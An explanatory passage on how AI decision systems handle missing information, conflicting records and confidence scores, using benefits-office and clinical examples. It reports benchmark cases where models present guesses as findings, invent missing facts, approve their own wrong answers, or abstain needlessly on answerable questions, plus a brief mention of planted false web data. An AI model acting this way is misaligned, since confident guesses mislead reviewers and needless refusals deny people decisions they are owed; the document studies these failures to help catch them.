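A physician classified the 125 wrong answers from the step-by-step runs. In 102 of them, the model filled in missing items with plausible values, typically by assuming that an unmentioned condition was absent, and decided on that basis. In 18 others, it based its decision on the fact that information was missing, and either abstained or chose the more serious verdict as a precaution.

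In one imputation error, Gemini 3 Pro assessed a 46-year-old man with an inflamed pancreas, using a scale on which a score of 3 or more meant severe disease. His four known items all scored 0 and four laboratory values were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. The model listed the missing values, reasoned that at least three would have to be abnormal, and answered "not met". That may be a fair guess, although these values tend to be abnormal together in severe disease. But the model presented the guess as a finding, and a doctor who read only the verdict would not know that half the items were missing.

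GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn. It abstained because the Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition at birth, was missing one of its five items, muscle tone. The other four already added up to 7, and 7 or more is normal. Muscle tone could only add points.

Watanabe and colleagues also tried a more cautious prompt, which warned that the user would go to prison for mistakes and told the model to abstain if unsure. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 73 to 86 percent on undeterminable cases but fell from 81 to 62 percent on determinable ones. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 50 to 67 percent on undeterminable cases and stayed at 100 percent on determinable ones, and GPT-4o improved on both. Their conclusion that reducing premature answers "inevitably" increases needless abstention is therefore stronger than their figures support.

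Asking a model to check its own work did not help. When o3-pro reviewed its 32 short answers to undeterminable cases, it approved all of them, but only 11 were right.

The same failure can deprive a claimant of an allowance. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) gave models eligibility cases that lacked between one and four critical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the applicant ineligible in 94 of 139 of these cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact. A model that treats unmentioned facts as absent would make this error, since eligibility usually depends on facts being present. Small gaps were the hardest to notice. With one fact missing, Sonnet 4.5 was right 7 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2, the best of the unaided models, was right 70 percent of the time with four missing.

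### Sixteen systems and 750 patient records

ClinDet-Bench used invented cases and gave the model all the evidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used real hospital records, and the systems had to find the evidence themselves. Clinicians developed 25 audit questions, and the team applied each to 30 patients, making 750 cases. Each of the 16 systems combined a model with software for searching records and hospital policies. The possible answers were the same four as in the group's *READY or Not*: yes, no, lack of data and medically ambiguous.

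The audit rules include a test of whether the available data are enough to decide. For example, one question is whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours after a CT scan, which shows up as a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A single high reading is enough to answer yes, because no other reading can cancel it, but answering no requires at least two normal readings, because the peak may have come at another time. For patients on long-term dialysis, the correct answer is that the case is ambiguous, however many readings there are, because creatinine no longer reflects how their own kidneys work.

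The systems were right on 65.3 to 76.1 percent of cases. They gave a definite answer in 21.3 to 55.3 percent of the cases where the information did not support one (over-commitment), and gave none in 7.3 to 16.5 percent of the cases where it did (over-abstention). Every system had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention.

The two rates have different denominators. The published percentages imply that 150 cases called for abstention and 600 had a definite answer, so the number of errors can be calculated.

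| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3%, or 32 cases | 11.2%, or 67 cases |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0%, or 48 cases | 10.5%, or 63 cases |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7%, or 58 cases | 7.7%, or 46 cases |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3%, or 83 cases | 10.5%, or 63 cases |

Opus 5 abstained on roughly 165 cases when 150 called for it, which by count contradicts Chatrath and colleagues' conclusion that every system abstains too little. But an office that escalated only those abstentions would send reviewers 63 cases that the record could settle and miss 48 that it could not. The mix in real work may differ, because the team chose the cases to include many difficult ones.

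Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest over-commitment, possibly in part because it searched less thoroughly. It consulted 69 percent of the record sources that the audits required, while the other systems consulted 81 to 90 percent. A "lack of data" answer is sound only if the system has searched for the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro also relied most on shortcuts that the audit rules forbid, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code. If only correct answers reached without these shortcuts are counted, its accuracy falls by 14.8 points and GPT-5.5's falls by 4.8.

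Three models voted on each case to produce the answer key, and clinicians checked a sample. The clinicians agreed with the key on all 46 sampled cases where the vote was unanimous, but on only 18 of the 24 where it was split. Some of the recorded errors on doubtful cases may therefore be errors in the key.

In one case, a patient with a scarred liver came into hospital confused, with fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid can cause such confusion, but nobody took a sample during the stay, so the record could neither confirm an infection nor rule it out. Thirteen of the 16 systems wrongly gave a definite answer, with confidence between 0.78 and 1.00, and seven of them answered that there was no infection. A threshold of 0.90 would have let six of the 13 wrong answers through.

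GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to point out that the fluid should have been tested, but it still answered "no", with a confidence of 0.88. The three systems that gave the right verdict, with confidences of 0, 0.50 and 0.95, met none of the requirements for a proper investigation, so even their answers would have given a reviewer little useful information.

Running a system again would not have exposed most such errors. When the team ran five systems three times each on 148 of the cases, the systems gave the same wrong answer all three times on 13.5 to 20.9 percent of them. More reasoning made little difference, with Claude Opus 4.8 right on 71.6 percent of cases at its lowest effort setting and 72.3 percent at its highest.

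### Has abstention improved?

Training models to reason seemed to make them worse at abstaining when they lacked the information to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight when the dose depends on weight. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

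The suspected cause is the reward used in training, which favours definite answers. A later paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that a different reward makes models better at abstaining on such tasks, which fits that explanation.

When a model fails to stop, it has often already recognised the problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that reasoning models could recognise flawed mathematics problems but still failed to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents. Of the runs where it should have stopped, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 79 percent, noticed the problem but went ahead in 17.5 percent, and missed the problem in only 1 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 68, 28 and 3 percent.

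The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on some tests. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about changes in the landscape over four decades of satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of the 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient, and in only 4.2 percent of runs on questions that required it to recognise something in the images. GPT-6 Sol did almost as well. Only 12 of the questions were unanswerable, but the results are further evidence that a model can abstain when the evidence is insufficient without often abstaining when it is sufficient.

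GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 of those runs. It also abstained in 38.8 percent of the recognition runs, usually after two or three steps and mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 recognition questions on every attempt, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. *NIBench* (2026), which has models judge scientific claims about the brain, found the same contrast. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were each right 73.1 percent of the time, but Opus 5.5 was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times.

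How often a model abstains is also a poor guide to whether it responds to the evidence. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, first with the right answer among the options and then without it. With the answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 percent for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

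Models can be more likely to answer without enough evidence when they have partial information or a lot of it. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that did not mention the answer with pages that named only the broader family it belongs to. One small model abstained 84 percent of the time with the first kind of page but 55 percent with the second, and many of the extra answers were wrong. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models about facts that were missing from a patient's record. They abstained on 88 to 99 percent of the questions when they saw only the latest visit, but on 70 to 91 percent when they saw the full record. A missing payslip may therefore be more likely to lead to a wrong decision when the rest of the claim file is long.

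### A separate check before the answer

Models often notice that information is missing and answer anyway, so it makes sense to check the evidence in a separate step. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren gave a rater model the question and the retrieved documents and asked only whether the documents were sufficient to infer the answer. The study then sorted the answers into correct, abstaining and wrong, to distinguish errors made with enough evidence from errors made without it. The check itself needs testing too. One of the prompts printed in the study swaps the definitions of its two labels, so that "sufficient" is defined as documents that are not sufficient.

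A benefits office can do part of this check without an AI model. Its rules list the facts that a decision needs, so an ordinary program can find which are missing, try the lowest and highest values each could take, and mark whether the claim can be decided. A language model is more useful for facts in letters and notes, where someone must first establish whether the file contains them.

The check should also indicate what to do next. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) criticises tests that only let a model decide or abstain, because they don't distinguish cases that one more fact could resolve from cases that need a clinician. It lets the model decide, ask for one more item of evidence, or defer to a clinician. Similarly, if a claimant's payslip is missing, the next step is to write to them for it, but if the file is complete and two officers could read it differently, a person should decide.

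Offering models the option to abstain can greatly reduce answers that the evidence doesn't support. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude models data-analysis questions after withdrawing the evidence needed to answer them. Without an option for insufficient data, the models still chose the expected answer in 77 percent of runs, presumably from what they already knew. With the option, they chose it in 31 percent and abstained in 57 percent. They never abstained when the data were intact. But when the evidence was reversed to point to a different answer, the models abstained in only 6 percent of runs and still gave the original answer in 21 percent.

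## Handle sources that contradict each other

A file can have every fact a decision needs and still not settle it if two of its records support opposite answers. In the benefits office, the payslip shows €1,420 and the tax record shows €1,610. Their average is €1,515, just over the €1,500 limit, so averaging them leads to a refusal even though neither document shows that the claimant earned that amount.

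Sometimes the conflict is only apparent. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, notes that sources can disagree because one is unreliable or because they describe different things, and that nobody should merge sources that describe different things. If the payslip covers March and the tax record covers January, both can be right, and the office needs only the figure for the month of the claim. Robodebt compared a yearly total with fortnightly reports and treated the difference as a debt. But if both documents cover March and show pay before tax, at least one is wrong.

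### Two doctors and a certain tumour

Programs that merge sources often produce a single answer with a single score, which can hide a disagreement completely. In the best-known example, devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh in 1979, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first gives meningitis a weight of 0.99, the second gives concussion 0.99, and both give a tumour only 0.01. Yet Dempster's rule, a standard formula for merging evidence, gives a tumour a weight of 1, or certainty.

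The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the rule in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that AI researchers took up the theory in 1981. Each source divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers. A source that cannot tell two answers apart may give weight to the pair, such as "meningitis or concussion".

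The rule multiplies the weight of every answer from one source by the weight of every answer from the other. If the two answers are compatible, the product goes to whatever they have in common. If they cannot both be true, the product counts as conflict.

| | Second doctor: concussion, 0.99 | Second doctor: tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: meningitis, 0.99 | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
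| First doctor: tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, tumour |

The conflicting products add up to 0.9999, a total known as K. The rule discards them and divides the rest by 1 − K, so that the weights add up to 1 again:

m(A) = (sum of the products that support A) / (1 − K)

For the tumour, that is 0.0001 / 0.0001, or 1. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) recommends showing K to the user as a warning instead of using it to rescale the weights. A senior physician who sees a conflict of 0.9999 will order more tests, while one who sees "tumour, 1.00" may not.

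The calculation treats both doctors as perfectly reliable. Discounting drops that assumption, and *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* (Lefèvre and Elouedi, 2013) gives the formula. If each doctor is 90 percent reliable, the program multiplies each doctor's weights by 0.9 and gives the remaining 0.1 to "any of the three", to cover the chance that the opinion is worthless. The first doctor's weights become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for a tumour and 0.1 for any of the three.

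| Result | Products that support it | Sum | After division by 1 − K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.891 × 0.1 | 0.0891 | 0.469 |
| Concussion | 0.1 × 0.891 | 0.0891 | 0.469 |
| Tumour | 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.010 |
| Undecided | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.053 |

K is now 0.81, and the two leading diagnoses each score 0.47, which is too low to pass any sensible threshold. Each doctor's chance of being reliable also falls, from 90 percent before they gave their opinions to 47 percent after, because two reliable doctors would hardly ever contradict each other like this.

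### The rule or its inputs

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the numbers put into it. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Marvin Cohen, 2013), written in the 1980s, reports Shafer's reply to an example with the same numbers. Applied to the doctors, his reply is that the first ruled out concussion by giving it a weight of zero, and the second did the same with meningitis. If both are perfectly reliable, only the tumour is left. Bayesian updating, the usual way to revise probabilities when evidence arrives, gives the same result from the same numbers.

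R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which accompanies a statistics package, builds on a 2005 defence by R. Haenni. It assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that either doctor's diagnosis could be right. The weight for "meningitis or concussion" is then 0.98, with neither disease favoured over the other.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting the inputs beforehand can't solve every problem with Dempster's rule, and proposes a different rule. But a new rule doesn't necessarily help if the inputs still contain zeros. Bychkova and her co-authors propose taking the lower of the two doctors' possibility values for each disease. They report that this leaves meningitis and concussion fully possible, but their formula actually gives both a value of zero, because each doctor assigns zero to the other's first choice. The tumour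 therefore ranks first again, with 0.01.

The defenders are right about Zadeh's example, but zeros like these are easy to produce by accident. A form that gives a doctor three boxes and no way to mark "not considered" will record a zero for every empty box. False certainty can appear even when the sources mostly agree. Suppose two doctors each give a tumour 0.99, but one gives the remaining 0.01 to meningitis and the other gives it to concussion. K is only 0.02, yet the rule again returns a tumour with certainty, although both doctors had some doubt.

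Discounting can also mislead, because a tiny difference between small discounts can give one answer a large lead. Marvin Cohen gives the example of two analysts who disagree about an object in an aerial photograph. With discounts of 1 percent for the first analyst and 2 percent for the second, their answers get 0.66 and 0.33. With discounts of 29 and 30 percent, they get about 0.42 and 0.40. Nobody can estimate an analyst's reliability to within one percentage point, so the two-to-one lead in the first calculation is meaningless. Cohen suggests treating a strong conflict as a clue that the sources are less reliable than they seemed, and revising the discounts before merging.

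K is also an imperfect measure of conflict because, as Martin points out, it can be above zero for two identical opinions. If two doctors both give meningitis 0.5 and a tumour 0.5, they agree, but K is 0.5. K also rises with the number of sources. Ten sources that all give 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to another have a K of 0.65. A program that uses K as a warning should compare it with the K that the same number of identical opinions would produce. An office with only two or three records per claim can instead check whether each record, taken alone, leads to the same decision.

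### The same report counted twice

Sources that agree can also mislead if one copied the other. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a report is nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises them to 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. If the second report is a copy of the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1. A system with a threshold of 0.95 that overlooks the copying acts on a case it should have escalated. If it mistakes ten copies for ten independent reports, it calculates odds of about 3.5 billion to 1.

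Dempster's rule doesn't prevent this error. When it merges two copies of an opinion with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger weight becomes 0.81 / 0.82, which is 98.8 percent again. Shafer restricts the rule to independent bodies of evidence for this reason. Lefèvre and Elouedi describe a "cautious" alternative by Thierry Denœux that leaves an opinion unchanged when a program merges it with itself. *Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence* (Pichon, 2024) presents extensions in which the designer specifies how the sources depend on each other.

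Sources can make the same errors without copying each other. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) counts two sources as dependent if they communicate or have the same background knowledge. Two doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook may make the same mistake without ever meeting. The paper's method for measuring dependence requires many cases that both sources have judged, such as two doctors' diagnoses of the same patients.

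The benefits office could do this with 1,000 old claims where two records each indicated a decision. Suppose each record was wrong on 100 of them.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 870 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 70 |
| They disagree | 180 | 60 |
| Right when they agree | 810 of 820, or 98.8% | 870 of 940, or 92.6% |

Shared errors make the records agree more often, so the pair looks more trustworthy even though its agreement is weaker evidence that the records are correct. The office can correct for this without modeling how the errors are related, by using the 92.6 percent as its confidence when the two records agree.

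### Date, origin and access

When two records conflict, their history often explains why. The relevant date is when the fact was true, but a database may instead record when someone last saved or copied the entry, which makes old information look new. The later record usually deserves more weight if the fact can change, as income does. A date of birth doesn't change, so a later record that differs may just contain a typing error.

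Origin means who observed the fact and how. A payslip and a tax record may both come from the employer's payroll software, so a mistake there would appear in both. A bank statement showing the amount received would be a better check, since it records the payment itself. Three documents that trace back to one phone call should count as one source. When nobody can establish where a record came from, the cautious choice is to assume that it repeats a source already in the file, which keeps the odds at 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1.

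The office should also know who could have altered each record and whether they would gain from it. A claimant could edit the PDF of a payslip but not the tax authority's database. That is a reason to ask the employer to confirm the amount, but her payslip may still be correct, since employers also file wrong figures.

People can also plant false data in sources that a system reads automatically, such as web pages, shared databases and uploaded documents. Someone who publishes the same false statement on ten websites creates ten sources that agree. A system should not become more confident as the number of agreeing pages grows unless it has evidence that different people wrote them independently. One contrary record that the forger could not reach may be the only sign of the fraud, and averaging would give it little weight against the other ten.

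### Comparing and voting among sensors

Engineers often install several sensors to measure the same thing so the system can compare their readings. With two sensors, a large difference shows that something is wrong but not which sensor has failed. With a third sensor, the system can take a vote. If three sensors measure an angle as 4.1, 4.3 and 21.0 degrees, their average is 9.8, which matches none of them. The middle value, 4.3, is hardly affected by the faulty reading.

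Voting works well when sensors fail separately. If each of three sensors independently fails on 1 flight in 100, two or more fail together on about 3 flights in 10,000. But if ice blocks all three on 1 flight in 1,000, this happens more than three times as often as the coincidental failures, and the vote is unanimous but wrong. Using sensors of different types, or putting them in different places, reduces this risk.

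The majority can also be wrong when every sensor is working. Lefèvre and Elouedi describe a case where an obstacle hides a target from several sensors, while one in a different position detects it clearly. A majority vote would discard the only informative reading. For a vehicle, a better rule is to slow down when any working sensor detects an obstacle.

### The second sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Its MCAS flight-control function pushes the nose down when that angle is too high. Before the aircraft was grounded, MCAS relied on a single sensor (Aviation Today, 2020). In both of the aircraft's fatal crashes, that sensor failed and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly (Fortune, 2020). The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 (Fox Business, *US House report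 blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*).

MCAS treated the false reading as a real high angle. Comparing it with the second sensor already on board would have exposed the problem. CBS News, summarising a congressional investigation, reports that a Boeing employee had questioned the use of one sensor during development. It also reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS activating when it should not have, and judged the condition "catastrophic". Pilots were therefore a weak substitute for the missing comparison, as the operator in Tempe was for a car that could slow down by itself.

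The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required new software before the aircraft could fly again. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), MCAS now needs readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. The time requirement presumably keeps a brief error in one sensor from disabling MCAS. MCAS can also act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and never so strongly that pilots cannot control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone. These limits matter because comparing the sensors cannot reveal an error when both are wrong by the same amount.

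Some commenters on the FAA's proposal objected that MCAS would not be available after a failure. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without it, so the function is allowed to switch off. A function that must always work has to survive any single failure, and two sensors and a comparison are not enough for that. A benefits decision falls between these two cases. The office can suspend the decision when two records disagree, but the claimant's rent is still due, so the suspension needs a deadline.

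### Language models and conflicting documents

When a language model answers from documents, two documents may contradict each other, or a document may contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call both knowledge conflicts. Models can handle contradictory evidence badly. Nazzal's small model stayed fairly confident when a patient's signs contradicted each other, and Claude models sometimes kept their original answer after researchers reversed the evidence.

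A model's instructions can prevent it from reporting a conflict. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting evidence, uses several prompts. One asks for a short report based on a set of documents, and another adds that the model should be cautious and acknowledge potential conflicts. A third, for multiple-choice questions, allows only the letter A or B as a reply, so a model that detects a contradiction can't report it. A benefits system that may output only "grant" or "refuse" has the same defect, however capable its model is.

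Several systems from 2026 treat conflicts as a separate task. *ConflictRAG* (2026) detects and resolves conflicts among retrieved documents. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) detects conflicts, reorders the documents and selects which ones the model will use. This can help when one document is plainly outdated. But if a program removes the losing document before the model answers, the model receives only consistent documents and may report high confidence. The program should pass on that it found a conflict and explain its choice. The method in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also aims for transparency about conflicts.

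A simple safeguard is to have the model extract the claimant's income and the month from each document without seeing the others. An ordinary program then compares the results and finds that €1,420 and €1,610 fall on opposite sides of the limit. The model can still misread a figure, but it can no longer resolve a contradiction between documents without reporting it.

To test the safeguard, the office can take 100 old files in which the payslip and the tax record agree, change the income in one document so that it crosses the limit, and count how many changes the system reports. It should alter the payslip in half the files and the tax record in the other half, since a system that always follows the tax record could ignore a changed payslip without anyone noticing. Changing both documents in the same way tests whether the model uses the income in the file or its own estimate of what such a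 claimant earns.

### When disagreement should override the score

Some disagreements should lead to escalation even if the final confidence is above the threshold, because the merging itself may have produced that confidence.

| Situation | Example | Why a high score is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Credible sources on the same fact and period support different decisions | Payslip of €1,420, tax record of €1,610 | The score depends on guesses about which source is more reliable |
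| The merged answer was no source's first choice | Two doctors and the tumour | The answer may have won only because the sources ruled out each other's choices |
| A small change in one source's assumed reliability reverses the decision or moves the score across the threshold | The analysts with discounts of 1 and 2 percent | Nobody knows the reliability that precisely |
| Sources that may be copies outweigh a contrary one | Ten web pages against one official record | The system may be counting one report ten times |

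The first rule applies only to differences that affect the decision. If the payslip shows €1,210 and the tax record shows €1,260, both figures are below the limit, so the office can grant the allowance. It should still log the difference, since a sudden increase in such differences may point to a fault in one of the databases.

When a person cannot respond in time, as in Tempe, escalation can only supplement a safe response the designers chose in advance, such as switching off MCAS.

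Overriding the score can also send reviewers far too many cases. If the payslip and the tax record support different decisions in 8 percent of 50,000 claims a year, the rule produces 4,000 reviews. The office can reduce that number by checking which source was right in past conflicts. Suppose it investigates 200 conflicts between payslips and tax records for the same month and finds that the tax record was right in 196. It could then follow the tax record in such cases with a confidence of 0.98, if an error rate of about 2 percent is acceptable. Unlike a merged score, that figure comes from cases in which the sources disagreed. It would no longer hold if employers changed how they report pay, so the office would have to keep investigating a sample of new conflicts.

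## Get a confidence score that tracks being right

The benefits office could trust its figure of 0.98 for conflicts between payslips and tax records because it came from the outcomes of past conflicts. Most confidence scores come instead from the model's internal calculations or from a confidence estimate in its output, so the office has to measure whether they track outcomes at all.

### Where scores come from

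The easiest score to get is a classifier's output probability. The program computes a raw number for each possible decision, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With raw numbers of 2 for "grant" and 0 for "refuse", "grant" gets 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. The probabilities have to add up to 1 even when a file resembles nothing in the classifier's training data. The classifier also treats an income that someone filled in for a missing value like any other income.

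A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, so a designer can use the average probability of the words in its answer as a confidence score. Damani, Puri and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and got scores that were far too high, because the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons. If the reasoning ends with "so the income is below the limit", the word "grant" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

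Disagreement among several models can also serve as a confidence score. A designer might train five models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ. The answers usually differ more where data are thin, but this measure can't reveal an error that all five share. Models from different companies share errors too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. On 47 percent of the questions that at least one model got wrong, four or more models were wrong. The automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their format. A provisional correction lowered the figure to 14 percent, but the models still tended to get the same questions wrong.

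A designer with only one model can ask it the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models from late 2025 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers matched, and abstained if they didn't. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 to 14 percent of questions, while its right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30 to 20 percent and right ones from 37 to 34 percent. This method misses any error that the model repeats, and the hospital systems in CliniCARE-Bench often repeated theirs.

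A designer can also ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works even when the developer keeps the model's internal probabilities private. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, and ordinary training never checks it against whether the answer was right.

Finally, a separate checker can learn from past answers marked right or wrong to predict whether a new answer is right. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes one that Microsoft uses in a service that reads forms and invoices. Microsoft chose a separate program because a language model can describe a misread value as fluently as a correct one. According to Filcik, an insurer that used the service to choose which values people should check cut its review work by nearly half. That figure doesn't measure errors among the values nobody checked. A checker learns only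 the kinds of mistake in its training examples, so it can fail on a new kind of form.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the outputs scored 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the actual values. A score can be well calibrated but useless for discrimination, or the reverse.

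The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts cases into bands by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band / all cases) × |mean confidence − accuracy|

Suppose the office scores 100 old claims.

| Confidence band | Claims | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
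|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 40 | 0.95 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 40 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 20 | 0.60 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.08, so confidence differs from accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this number depends on the choice of bands. If the office puts all 100 claims in a single band, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.82 and the ECE drops to zero, because the excess at the top cancels the shortfall at the bottom.

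A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless. The office could replace the model's scores with 0.82 for each of the 100 claims. Exactly 82 are right, so the ECE is zero however many bands it uses. But a threshold of 0.80 lets all 18 errors through, a threshold of 0.85 sends every claim to a reviewer, and no threshold separates wrong decisions from right ones.

Suppose the score is 0.60 for every right decision and 0.40 for every wrong one. Its ECE is a terrible 0.40, yet a threshold of 0.50 would stop every error. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives an example in which the score estimates the chance of a fault. Every faulty record gets 0.40 and every sound one gets 0.10, so a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, while the default of 0.50 flags none of the faulty records.

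Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten claims used earlier to explain the threshold include seven right decisions and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right decision scores higher in 19 of them, giving an AUROC of 0.90. In the other two pairs, claim F, which was wrong, scored 0.79 and outranked claims G and H, which were right. Giving every claim a score of 0.82 would produce an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair would tie.

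The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and a lower score is better. It can still mislead an office that wants to sort cases. The constant score of 0.82 has a Brier score of 0.148, slightly better than the 0.16 of the score that separates every error. An office should check discrimination separately, especially since poor calibration is much easier to fix afterwards than poor discrimination.

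### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so guessing always gives a better expected score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that confident falsehoods persist because developers train and select models to do well on such tests. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

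*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. A ranking by accuracy therefore puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

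Kalai and his co-authors propose a penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect this many points from answering:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, or c − ct > t − ct. The ct terms cancel, leaving c > t.

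With t at 0.9, an error loses 9 points. If a model is 80 percent likely to be right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95 percent, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or half a point, so it should answer. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2. With t at zero, there is no penalty, so the test rewards every guess, as ordinary tests do.

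The rule changes a model's behaviour only if the model is given it, so the proposal includes stating the penalty in the question. The 2026 paper tested this on the same four models. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below the zero they would have got by always abstaining, even with instructions on when to abstain. A stated penalty doesn't help much if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

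Kalai and colleagues also distinguish two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Some errors are unavoidable at this stage. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. But predicting words well also requires calibrated probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model earns rewards for good answers.

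Right-or-wrong grading explains the guessing better than it explains the inflated confidence scores. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a model gets the same reward whether it states 55 percent or 99 percent confidence. The grading therefore encourages neither exaggerated nor accurate scores.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

Damani and his co-authors gave models a reason to be accurate. Their reward for each answer is

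R − (q − R)²

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 0.9 loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.1 loses only 0.01. For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

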